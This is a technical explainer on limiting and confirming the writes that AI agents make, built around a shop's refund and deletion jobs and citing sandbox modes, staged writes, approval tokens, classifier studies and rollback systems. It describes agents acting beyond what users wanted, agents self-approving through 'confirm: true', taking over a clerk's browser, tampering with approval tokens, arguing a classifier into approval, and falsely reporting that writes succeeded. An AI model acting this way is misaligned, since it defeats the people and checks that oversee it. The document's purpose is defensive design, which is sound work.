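OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles missing permission differently. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled runs use the owner's default sandbox settings. In read-only mode, calls that would modify files or use the network fail. In the next, more permissive mode, the agent can change files inside its workspace, but it can't use the network or change files elsewhere unless the owner has allowed particular commands. OpenAI warns that background runs with full access carry higher risk.

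During a night run, it is better for a call to fail than to ask the owner a question, because the agent can carry on with the next item. However, the run inherits an access setting that the owner may have chosen for daytime work. If she uses full access while watching the screen, the night run also has full access unless she changes the setting.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's system for scheduled agents keeps write permission away from the agent altogether. GitHub describes the process roughly as follows:

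1. A timer or an event starts the agent in a sandbox, where it can read the repository but not change it.
2. The agent records each write it wants as a structured request, for example to open an issue with a certain title.
3. A separate job scans the requests and blocks suspicious ones.
4. Another job, which has write permission, carries out the requests that the owner's settings allow.

These are staged writes, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives each kind its own limit. By default, a run can create one issue, add one comment and close ten pull requests (proposed code changes). Code-scanning alerts have no limit. If a compromised agent asks for 500 new issues, the write job creates only one. The owner can also require a reviewer to approve the write job before it runs, so that the agent works at night and a person releases the changes in the morning.

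A write that depends on an earlier one doesn't run if the earlier one failed or might have failed. The shop could use the same rule to send "your refund is on its way" only after the refund succeeds.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview mode in which the agent does its full work, but the system skips the writes and lists them in a summary. An owner can preview only the riskier writes, such as pull requests, and let comments go through as usual. GitHub suggests testing a new workflow this way on real events until the output looks right.

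The design has exceptions that an owner could easily miss:

- If she declares no writes, the system still lets the agent create one issue per run. She has to switch this off explicitly.
- It also opens an issue when a workflow fails, unless she turns that off.
- There is no rollback. If the third of five linked writes fails, the first two stay.
- With the right settings, the write job can merge code without anyone looking at it.
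- A permission called id-token: write lets a workflow request a credential for an outside cloud provider. GitHub allows this without staged writes, so the agent's reach then depends on what the cloud provider accepts.

An extra issue does little harm in most repositories, and the failure reports are useful. The cloud credential matters far more because it can allow changes that bypass the write job.

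The separate job checks the kind, number and form of the requests, and scans them for signs of an attack. It can't tell whether an issue is correct or a pull request is a good idea. The agent also doesn't learn during its run whether a write succeeded, because the reply confirms only that the system recorded the request. If the agent ends by reporting that it created an issue, the report may be false.

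The shop's order server already resembles the write job, because it holds the payment key and the agent doesn't. Staging would let the server check the whole batch before any money moves. On a night with 19 proposed refunds instead of the usual eight, it could hold all of them for a clerk to review. If it paid each refund as the agent requested it, most of the money would be gone before the unusual number became apparent.

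### A specification for the 02:00 job

These settings would suit the shop's refund run, assuming that the shop is in New York.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Start | 07:00 UTC, which is 02:00 locally in winter and 03:00 in summer |
| Late start | Up to 30 minutes; after that, skip the night and don't catch up |
| Identity | An account that only this job uses |
| Grant | issue_refund on returned orders, one refund each, for this scheduled time, until 06:00 New York time |
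| Cap | 20 refunds, at most $100 each and $800 in total |
| Overlap | Skip the run if the previous one hasn't finished, and never process two refunds for one order at once |
| Retries | Three, with the same idempotency key; then mark the outcome as unknown |
| Refused writes | Put them in a queue for a clerk and continue |
| Report | Send one by 06:15 after every run, even if nothing changed |
| Alarm | Alert the owner if no report has arrived by 06:30 |

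The separate identity lets the owner withdraw the job's access without locking out a clerk, and the log shows which writes came from the job. Anthropic's cloud tasks act under the owner's linked accounts, so a refund at 02:00 would look as if she had made it herself. Cursor lets a team administrator run automations under a shared service account instead. That's better, but if several jobs share the account, the log still doesn't show which one made a change.

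The queue saves refused calls for a clerk to review, so the work isn't lost. If an agent finds two customer records that are probably duplicates, it can't delete either one, but it can queue the pair. Each entry should contain the exact call, the reason for the refusal and the time. When the clerk approves a refund at 09:00, the server has to check the order again, because the customer may have cancelled the return or received the money since the refusal. Entries should expire after about three days, and nothing in the queue should run automatically when the next grant begins.

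The server has to write the report from its own records, because a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's mistakes, such as wrongly believing that a refund went through. The report needs the number and total of refunds paid, the refusals with their reasons, and every order whose outcome is unknown. The server should send the report even on nights with no refunds, so that the owner can tell them from nights with no run.

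The owner can also have the server issue the next night's grant only if someone has opened at least one of the last three reports. If everyone stops opening them, the job stops after three nights and can lose at most 3 × $800 = $2,400 in that time. If grants renewed automatically without this rule, a month of neglect could cost $24,000. Someone can open a report without reading it, but the rule still covers the common case in which the person who used to read the reports has changed jobs.

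The alarm covers nights when nothing runs, which can happen for many ordinary reasons. Kubernetes may not create a job. A laptop may be asleep. If the link to GitHub expires, Anthropic's cloud service skips a task's runs and turns the task off after 72 hours. Cursor sends no notification when an MCP server rejects an automation. The alarm has to run on a different system from the scheduler, because an outage that stops the job could otherwise stop the alarm too.

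## Previewing a change and getting it confirmed

In a two-step write, the first call returns a preview, which describes the change without making it, and the second call carries it out. Suppose an agent flags two customer records as duplicates during a night run, and a clerk opens the queue at 09:00 to review them. Before anyone deletes one of the records, the preview shows the clerk exactly what would be deleted, and the server has to make sure that the second call deletes nothing else.

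### A two-step deletion

The clerk asks the agent to deal with the pair. At 09:05 it calls delete_customer for customer 2207. The server deletes nothing and returns a question for the clerk:

> Permanently delete customer 2207, M. Keller, born 1961? This also deletes 2 saved addresses and the history of 11 orders. The customer has no open orders or pending refunds. Customer 2291 has the same surname and address but was born in 1988.

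The two customers are probably a mother and daughter, so the clerk says no. "Delete customer 2207?" would have given her no reason to.

If the birth years had matched and she had approved, the second call would have had to present the token that the server issued with the preview. That token covers six things.

| Field | Value | What the server can refuse because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | delete_customer | Using approval for an address change to delete a record |
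| Arguments | Customer 2207 | Deleting customer 2291 instead |
| Version of the target | A digest of the data behind the preview | Deleting a record that has changed since the clerk saw it |
| Caller | The agent's credential for this clerk | Another program using a token it found in a log |
| Expiry | 09:15 | Using yesterday's approval |
| Single-use number | A random value | Using one approval twice |

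A digest is a short string calculated from some data, and it changes if the data does. If customer 2207 places an order at 09:08 and the clerk approves the deletion at 09:10, she has approved an outdated preview. The preview's digest doesn't match the digest of the current data, so the server refuses the call and prepares a new preview. A version number on the customer record alone would miss the new order, because orders are in another table. The digest has to include everything that matters to the decision. It also has to leave out details that change constantly, such as the time of the customer's last visit, because they would make the server reject good approvals.

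The server must check the digest, mark the token as used and delete the record in one indivisible step. Otherwise an order could arrive between the check and the deletion. If the token has expired, the server should return a tool error that gives the reason. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for expired identifiers in general.

Körbächer's *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes two ways to build such a token. The token can either hold all the fields itself, with a signature that only the server can produce, or refer to a record that the server keeps. Körbächer generally prefers the self-contained kind for small, short jobs because any copy of the server can then handle the second call without shared storage. But he adds that a destructive operation that must run at most once needs some stored record anyway. The shop already has a database, so a random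 string that points to a stored record is probably simpler.

### Making the preview exact

A preview is only useful if it shows what the write will actually do. To preview a database deletion, the server can run it inside a transaction, list the affected rows, and then roll the transaction back. This finds linked records that a programmer writing the preview by hand might forget. Sending an email can't be rolled back, so the best preview is the full text and the recipient's address.

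*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of coding agents, shows why a command's effects matter more than its wording. It gives an automated approver a short report of what a command did in a sandbox. In one case, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the report showed the old code being replaced by a comment. In another, a database update also dropped three tables, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. Both commands were exactly what the user had requested, so nobody could have found the problem by comparing the command with the request.

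The reports had a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of what happened. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report, and the sandbox added 0.5 seconds to each command the approver allowed. These two cases are illustrations and don't show how often a preview prevents harm. A sandbox also can't reproduce every effect of a change. For example, a test copy of the shop can show that a refund would leave the account, but not how the real payment company will respond.

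### Terraform's saved plans and HTTP's If-Match

Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from written descriptions, has a similar two-step process. An operator saves a plan that lists what Terraform would create, change and destroy, and then tells Terraform to apply that file. Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation again, because it treats the saved plan as already approved. It rejects the plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was saved. A change that someone makes by hand on the cloud provider's website may not be in that record, so Terraform can miss it. Checking for changes is easier for the shop's server because it owns the data it checks.

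HTTP has a smaller version of the same protection. A server can label each version of a resource with a tag, and a client can send that tag back in an If-Match header. If the resource has changed, the tag no longer matches and the server doesn't carry out the request. This prevents a user from overwriting a colleague's edit without having seen it.

If-Match checks only the target's version. It has no expiry time of its own and doesn't involve approval. Unless the server requires the header, a client can skip the check by leaving it out. A builder who uses If-Match for agents should make the server refuse any write without it.

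### Why "confirm: true" isn't a confirmation

Some tools run only if an argument called `confirm` is true. But the agent fills in the arguments, and a model given a tool description that says `confirm` must be true will set it for the same reason it supplies a customer number: the call fails otherwise. The value is therefore no evidence of what a person wants.

A token has the same weakness if the agent carries it, as in Zscaler's fallback for clients that can't display a question. The token shows that the server made a preview and that the data hasn't changed, but not that anybody saw the preview. The approval has to reach the server by a route that the agent can't use.

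| Channel | Could the agent answer for itself? |
|---|---|
| An argument such as confirm: true | Yes |
| A message from the agent that the user has agreed | Yes |
| A question that the client displays | Not normally, but the client's code could answer without displaying it |
| A web page that requires the clerk's login | Only if the agent can use her browser or saved login |
| A security key that the clerk has to touch | No, if the server requires the touch for this particular change |

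The web page is a good choice for the shop as long as the agent runs under its own account, because an agent that can control the clerk's browser could open the page and press the button. If the owner can't separate the agent from the clerk's account, she needs something physical, such as the security key. The key prevents the agent from approving a change for the clerk, though the clerk may still approve one without reading it.

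The server should also write the confirmation question, because a mistaken agent will describe its mistake as sensible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar precaution. Before a classifier reviews the agent's actions, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the session so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A clerk may still want to know why the agent proposed the deletion, so the page can show the agent's reason below the facts, labelled as the agent's.

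### What MCP offers for asking the user

The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how a server sends a question during a call. Previously, the server sent the question while the original call stayed open, which was awkward for companies whose servers keep nothing in memory between requests. In the release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), a product head at the database company Supabase says the new method lets its tools confirm a query that would delete data.

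Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the sequence, which for the shop would go as follows:

1. The agent calls delete_customer, and the client passes the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. It attaches a question and an opaque string called requestState.
3. The client puts the question to the clerk.
4. The client repeats the original call with her answer and the unchanged string.

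The string can serve as the token, and the agent never has to handle it. The specification requires the server to treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string affects authorisation, access or business logic, the server must protect it against tampering. Körbächer gives an example of an unprotected string that lists files to delete and records that the server hasn't yet asked for confirmation. A dishonest client could advance that record to the next step and name a different file, and the server would delete it as though someone had agreed.

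The specification also recommends that the string identify the user, expire soon and include a digest of the important arguments. It warns that these measures don't guarantee single use, which the server has to enforce itself. The recommendations don't include the target's version, so a server that follows them exactly will still accept the clerk's approval after customer 2207 has placed a new order.

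Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two modes for MCP's elicitation feature. In form mode, the client displays a message and a few simple fields. The fields can have default values, which clients that support defaults should pre-fill, so a box labelled "Delete this customer" should default to no. The form can't contain nested data, so any preview has to fit in the message. A preview of one customer fits easily, but a preview of 40 would be hard to read.

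The sample question "Delete 3 files?" in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post about the release candidate is valid even though it doesn't name the files. The sample illustrates the message format, but a builder who copied it would get approvals from people who don't know which files they're deleting.

In URL mode, the client asks the clerk to open a web page, and her actions there don't pass through the client. The specification intends this mode for passwords, payments and other sensitive operations. A page also has room for a long preview. Three of the rules matter particularly for a deletion:

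- "Accept" means only that the clerk agreed to open the page. The server has to check its own records to find out whether she then approved the deletion.
- The server must verify who opens the page. Otherwise, someone could start a request and trick a colleague into completing it.
- The client must not fetch the page ahead of time. The builder should still put the approval behind a POST request, in case some other program follows the link as Google's accelerator did.

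Neither mode proves that a person answered in the client. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby library passes each question to code that the client's developer registered, then repeats the call automatically. That code might show a dialog box or accept everything. An owner who controls the client can check which it does. If anyone can connect with any client, the server should use its own page to confirm important writes.

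Since July, the server may also use MCP to ask someone a question only while it is processing a client's request. This spares users unprompted questions, but it means the night run's queue needs another way to reach the clerk, such as email or a page she opens each morning.

### Silence counts as refusal

The shop allows a write only if someone explicitly accepts that exact change before the token expires. It treats any other outcome, including no answer, as a refusal.

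| What comes back | What the server does |
|---|---|
| Accept | Checks the token and the data, then makes the change |
| Decline | Refuses, and doesn't ask about the same change again that day |
| Cancel | Refuses for now, but may ask again later |
| An answer the server doesn't recognise | Refuses |
| Nothing | Lets the token expire |
| The client can't display a question | Refuses at once and gives the reason |

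MCP separates decline from cancel because closing a window isn't the same as choosing "no". A cancel can also mean that the browser failed to load the page. The difference affects whether to ask again, but neither answer permits the write. MCP doesn't specify how to handle an unknown answer. Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, requires agents to treat an unknown answer as a cancel, and the shop's server can reasonably do the same.

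The July design makes it fairly easy to handle a question that gets no answer. The first request has already ended by the time the clerk sees the question, so if the client never sends another request, no code runs unless a developer has added a timer that approves pending changes.

Asking too often can also lead to a bad approval, since someone who has declined four times may accept the fifth request just to stop being asked. MCP lets a server repeat a question until it has the information it needs, and Körbächer advises counting the rounds and refusing after a set number. An agent can also make the same call again after a refusal, so the shop's server should count requests for the same deletion across calls.

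In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If it's running without an interface, it ends the process instead, which is abrupt but safer than continuing to try.

### How often people say yes

All of this assumes that the person reads the question, and figures from Anthropic suggest that many people don't. Its article on how it built auto mode, published by early April 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

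The company doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way, so they don't establish that people became less careful. A high approval rate isn't a fault in itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. Measuring whether people notice the bad requests requires knowing which ones are bad.

Other figures in the August article are harder to dismiss. In Claude Code, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. People who do this at least think the product asks for confirmation too often.

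Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of that difference must come from what users were asked to approve. A person can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, but she rarely has a reason to object to a request to list the files in a folder. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones.

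### Anthropic's test of people and its classifier

Anthropic tested this directly before making auto mode the default. It sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result, but it describes the test in some detail.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

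| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Having one of these people review commands alongside the classifier would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic reports the totals, the 800 commands that only the classifier stopped, and the 6 that only people stopped. The other figures follow from these.

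People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the most useful finding for interface designers, because they can change the number of prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on her own company's data, because a dangerous command in the study would have damaged nothing they owned. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The shop's clerk's catch rate may not match the study's 13.6%, but it would be hard to argue from this result that she catches nearly everything.

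Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

The earlier article gives a less favourable figure for the classifier, which missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A confirmation that names one exact change avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret an earlier remark.

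### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of tasks in running software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left out how far the agent could go, how much the action might affect or how risky it was. The prompts led to 253 state-changing actions, and the researchers compared each one with their own record of the correct decisions. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

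The 81% and 11% miss rates for the same product come from tests that measured different things. Anthropic's August study used commands that were clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the instructions didn't make clear what the agent was allowed to do, and they describe their workload as fundamentally different from the one behind Anthropic's earlier figures. They also had to decide which actions counted as unauthorised, and reasonable people might disagree with some of those decisions in ambiguous cases.

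The product also changed between the tests. After Ji and colleagues published in April, Anthropic strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody seems to have repeated Ji and colleagues' test on the newer version, so it's unclear how much of the 81% remains.

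Ji and colleagues didn't test people, so their result doesn't show that a clerk would do better. A clerk who knows what the owner intended might, but one who approves by habit would miss these cases too. The shop should make the request less ambiguous before anyone reviews it. For example, a preview can name the three records to be deleted, so the reviewer doesn't have to guess what "Clean up the customer records" means.

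### What the catch rates are worth to the shop

The expected-loss calculation was based on the assumption that a clerk caught every mistake and saved the full $10,000 a month. The savings are smaller with the catch rates from Anthropic's test.

| Reviewer | Share caught | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who checks every write | 13.6% | About $1,360 | About $8,640 |
| The classifier | 89% | About $8,900 | About $1,100 |

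Checking every write costs about $333 a month, so even a reviewer who misses most mistakes is worth paying for if no better check is available. After 50 prompts, when the reviewer catches only 5% of mistakes, the saving falls to $500 and barely covers the cost.

A human reviewer adds much less once the classifier is in place. Six extra catches in 1,053 are worth about $57 a month, far below the $333 cost of checking everything. If she checks only the 50 deletions and refunds that carry nearly all the risk, her time costs about $17, and the extra check is again worth more than it costs.

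The calculation applies a rate from one setting to another. The commands in Anthropic's test looked dangerous, but a refund to the wrong customer looks the same as a refund to the right one. With the 19% catch rate from the independent stress test, the classifier would save only about $1,900. Even an 89% catch rate won't save the shop if the missed mistakes include the $2 million one.

The sum also leaves out wrong refusals. In Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' ordinary work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate it would block about four of the shop's good writes a month, which a clerk could easily sort out. The rate could be much higher for tasks the classifier wasn't built for, and the owner won't know until she tries it.

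### Fewer questions about bigger decisions

The server should rarely prompt a person, and only to confirm a whole plan or a step that nobody can undo. The shop's agent makes 1,000 writes a month, or about 45 each working day. If the clerk has to confirm all of them, she reaches the 50-prompt mark early on the second day. If she confirms only the 50 risky ones, she sees two or three a day and has time to look at the order before she answers. Grants, limits and automated checks can cover the other writes.

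Approving a plan once takes less effort than approving each step separately. For example, an agent might propose 14 refunds together. The preview should list each order and amount, give the total, and put unusual refunds at the top, since the clerk reviewing them could easily miss a wrong one further down. The confirmation token covers only that exact list, so the agent has to ask again if it adds a refund or changes an amount. The clerk should also be able to remove one refund and approve the rest, because if she can only accept or reject the whole list, she is more likely to accept one that is mostly right.

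Approving a plan shouldn't also approve a step that is much more harmful than the others. If the agent proposes nine address changes and one deletion, the deletion needs its own confirmation. Similarly, Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on its classifier.

For the shop, this gives the following rules while a clerk is present.

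| Operation | When the server asks her |
|---|---|
| find_orders | Never |
| export_report | When the destination is anywhere except the private folder |
| update_address | When the courier already has the parcel |
| issue_refund | Once for each batch, and separately for any refund above $100 |
| send_email | When the agent wrote the text itself, but not for a fixed template that the owner has granted |
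| delete_customer | Every time |

The owner should count the questions these rules produce. If the clerk gets 50 a day, the owner should improve the grant or reduce the set of tools, because telling the clerk to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long.

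## Undoing a change that went through

Some wrong writes will pass every check, so the owner needs a way to deal with them after the server accepts them. Three methods are available, each suited to different writes.

| Method | What it does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Puts back the earlier state | Data that the shop controls and nobody outside has used, such as an address the courier hasn't received |
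| Compensation | Offsets the write with another action | Writes that someone outside has already received, such as a refund |
| Delayed execution | Holds the write so that a person or program can still cancel it | Writes that nobody can recall, such as an email |

Undoing a single task often takes more than one method. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits local files, inserts database rows and calls a web service. These systems keep old versions in different ways, or not at all. The paper proposes giving the whole task one identifier and recording every write under it. To abort the task, the software would restore a snapshot where the system keeps versions and run a compensating action where it doesn't. The shop can start by logging each write under the night run's scheduled time, together with the method for undoing it.

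### Three conditions for an exact restoration

A rollback is exact only if it meets the three conditions Waghmare and Sufi set for their restorable class: the earlier state was fully recorded, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first. Suppose the log shows that a customer's address was 4 Elm Street until the agent changed it by mistake at 02:11. If only a manager can edit old records, the agent can't restore the address alone. If the courier has already downloaded the day's addresses, correcting the record won't redirect her parcel.

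Even when all three conditions hold, restoring the old state can overwrite changes a colleague has since made to the same data. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, Git, databases and browser drafts.

### How a snapshot erases later work

Suppose the shop keeps its returns policy in a text file. The agent wrongly changes "30 days" to "60 days", and an hour later a colleague adds a paragraph about gift cards. Somebody then notices the mistake. There are three ways to undo it:

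- Restoring the whole file from a snapshot brings back "30 days" and deletes the gift-card paragraph.
- A conditional restore first checks whether the file is still exactly as the agent left it. It isn't, so the software changes nothing and asks a person.
- A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the file now. It reverses only the agent's edit, so the policy says "30 days" and keeps the new paragraph.

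If the colleague had instead changed "60 days" to "45 days", the merge would have found two edits to the same line and left the decision to a person.

Waghmare and Sufi ran these three methods on four versions of a text file that differed in character set and line endings, and got the same results for all four.

| Later edit by someone else | Whole snapshot | Conditional restore | Three-way merge |
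|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

In another test, the agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and the undo command dropped the table. This returned the database to its original state but deleted the other person's row. The undo would pass a check that only compares the final state with the original.

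The database and Git tests covered six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of text, and repeating all of them gave the same results. Ordinary undo commands often worked. For example, a soft reset, which moves a Git branch back one commit without touching the files, reversed a simple commit. But after a colleague had added a commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A check on the latest commit prevented this by blocking the undo.

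The database tool for running updates also committed each change before it replied, so a later ROLLBACK command had nothing to roll back. Saving the old value beforehand solved this. The shop could reverse a wrong address in the same way:

```
UPDATE customers SET delivery_address = '4 Elm Street'
WHERE id = 2291 AND delivery_address = '9 Oak Avenue';
```

Because of the last condition, the restore command matches no row if the customer has since corrected the address herself, so it doesn't overwrite her correction. In the tests, this kind of update worked when the row was unchanged, even if someone had edited another row, and did nothing when someone had edited the same row.

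An agent that controls a browser can also destroy work by closing a tab with a half-written form in it. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing drafts in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, then used each browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

| Where the draft was | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | All of it returned | Nothing returned |
| Text box with session storage | All of it returned | Nothing returned |
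| Text box that saved every change locally | All of it returned | All of it returned |
| Text box that saved only the first edit | All of it returned | Only the first edit returned |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Nothing returned | Nothing returned |

Opening the page's address in a new tab was less reliable. In all three browsers, only the form that saved every change brought back the full draft. The browsers differed in version and in how the researchers controlled them, so the results can't show that one engine is better than another. Still, "reopen closed tab" isn't a dependable undo unless the builder has tested it with the form in question.

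All these scenarios were chosen by hand and used made-up data, so the counts aren't estimates of how often recovery fails. The later edits also came one at a time, and nobody tested what happens if a colleague saves a change between the check and the restore. That is why the shop's SQL command checks and restores in a single step.

### Sagas and compensating steps

When a task spans several systems, no single rollback covers it. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long-running database work in 1987. A saga splits the work into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step that might need offsetting with a compensating step C. Either all the steps succeed, or the system compensates for the completed ones in reverse order:

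T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose a customer reports a damaged lamp and asks the shop to send the rest of her order to a new address. The agent updates the address, refunds $80 for the lamp and tries to email her, but the mail provider rejects the email.

| Step | Action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Change the address to 9 Oak Avenue | |
| T₂ | Refund $80 | |
| T₃ | Send the email, which fails | |
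| C₂ | Ask the payment company to cancel the refund, or the customer to repay it | She may keep the money, and she may already have seen it on her statement |
| C₁ | Restore 4 Elm Street if nobody has changed the address since | The courier may have a copy of the new address |

The reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If a saga opens an account and then puts money into it, the system has to take the money out before closing the account. The shop's two compensations are independent, so the server can still restore the address if it can't cancel the refund.

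The table follows the pattern, but taking back the customer's $80 because her mailbox is full would treat her poorly, since her lamp is still broken. The shop should keep the first two steps and either retry the email later or have a clerk phone her. Compensation makes sense when the failure means that the earlier steps should be reversed, for example if it turns out that the server refunded the wrong order.

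A step that appears to have failed may also have succeeded. If the mail provider timed out instead of rejecting the message, the email may still have gone out, and the customer may be reading that her refund is on its way while the server tries to cancel it. The saga then needs another compensation, a correcting email, which she may not read. It's safer to put steps that can't be undone after everything that could cause the saga to fail.

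The server needs permission to compensate as well as to act. If the night run's grant expires at 06:00 and a saga fails at 06:01, a strict server would refuse to put the old address back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles this by letting the rule that authorises an action also authorise its compensation. The shop can do the same, provided the extra permission covers only writing back the saved address. It should also use an idempotency key for the compensation, since a retry could otherwise charge the customer twice.

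SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to plans made by language models. According to Kang and colleagues, it generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. This saves programmers from writing them all, but a generated compensation can be wrong, and the shop would discover the error only while trying to recover.

Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM on the same customer-service tasks as POLAR. It scored higher than the unguarded agent in seven of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The two strongest models did worse with it in every setting. These scores measure completed tasks, and the adaptation isn't a faithful copy, so they don't show how well SagaLLM's compensations work.

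### How Cordon holds external effects

Compensation starts after the customer has received the money or the message. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends nothing out until the agent has finished the whole task. The system resembles the staged writes of GitHub's agents, but it also covers local files and tracks how data moved from one step to the next.

1. The agent edits files in a shadow copy. It can see its own edits, but nobody else can.
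2. Calls that would reach the outside world go into an outbox, with their content, destination and an idempotency key.
3. When the task ends, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the agent's permissions together.
4. If the check passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task can catch problems that checking each call would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for colleagues. Reading the logs and telling the team are both necessary, but the message may contain something derived from the key, and only a system that has tracked the summary back to the logs can detect that.

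Chen and colleagues built 45 tasks that each contained a violation of this sort. An agent without protection committed the violation in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that its rules address, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Cordon would probably allow a refund to the wrong customer if it was sent with valid permission and contained no secret data.

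The effect on speed depends on whether the measurement includes waiting for approval.

| Setting | Mean time per task |
|---|---|
| No protection | 25.55 s |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.35 s |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.64 s |
| Cordon, a mixture | 31.12 s |

Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks took about 25% to 28% less time with Cordon than without it. Much of this saving came from stopping dangerous tasks before the agent had finished them. Every task in the set was dangerous, so an owner shouldn't expect ordinary work to speed up. Cordon's own checks and records used 22% to 23% of running time, which is a better guide to its overhead. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents scored about the same with and without Cordon.

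Cordon also undid failed file changes more completely than Git. In 15 trials, the agent could continue correctly after every rollback with Cordon, after 12 with a Git reset followed by a cleanup, and after none with a plain reset. The plain reset left new files behind, and adding a cleanup still didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback took 4 milliseconds, but it had done much of the work in advance. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and check took 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

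While a call is held, the agent also has to work without its result. It can't put a tracking number in an email if the courier booking is still in the outbox. Cordon can't take back a message once it has been released. If the computer crashes during the release, Cordon resends a message only when there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete, and otherwise leaves the case for audit or compensation. It offers no rollback for tools whose effects it can't observe.

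### STRATUS and Atomix

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services. It can't wait until the end of a task to make changes, because an agent has to restart a server to find out whether the restart helped. Kang and colleagues report that STRATUS divides the repair into limited transactions, takes a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. A severity score determines whether STRATUS keeps the result. If not, a separate undo agent reverses the actions.

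*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by letting reversible outside effects happen during the task and holding back those that can't be reversed.

| | Cordon | Atomix | STRATUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| When outside effects happen | After the whole task passes its checks | During the task if reversible, otherwise at the end | During the task |
| What must be true to keep the result | The data flow, permissions and planned effects satisfy the rules | No earlier conflicting work can still arrive | The severity score is acceptable |
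| What happens on failure | Cancels unsent effects and discards local changes | Cancels unsent effects and compensates for the others where possible | Reverses the recorded actions |

When several agents are working at once, Atomix waits to commit a task until no earlier task can still touch the same record. Suppose the dispute agent and the night agent are both working on order 5498. If the night agent commits first, it may act on a status that the dispute agent is about to change.

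Mohammadi and colleagues report better recovery from injected faults and no leaked irreversible actions, as long as the actions were labelled correctly. An email mislabelled as reversible would go out at once. Cordon's approach is safer for the shop's refunds and emails because the shop loses little by waiting a few minutes. But if an agent has to diagnose a broken server, holding everything would prevent it from learning anything.

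Sun, Wang and Li (2026) use the same vocabulary for data analysis in *Agentic Transaction*. Their agent adds only validated steps to its workspace and discards failed ones. This is easier than what the shop needs, because a discarded calculation usually hasn't triggered a payment or an email.

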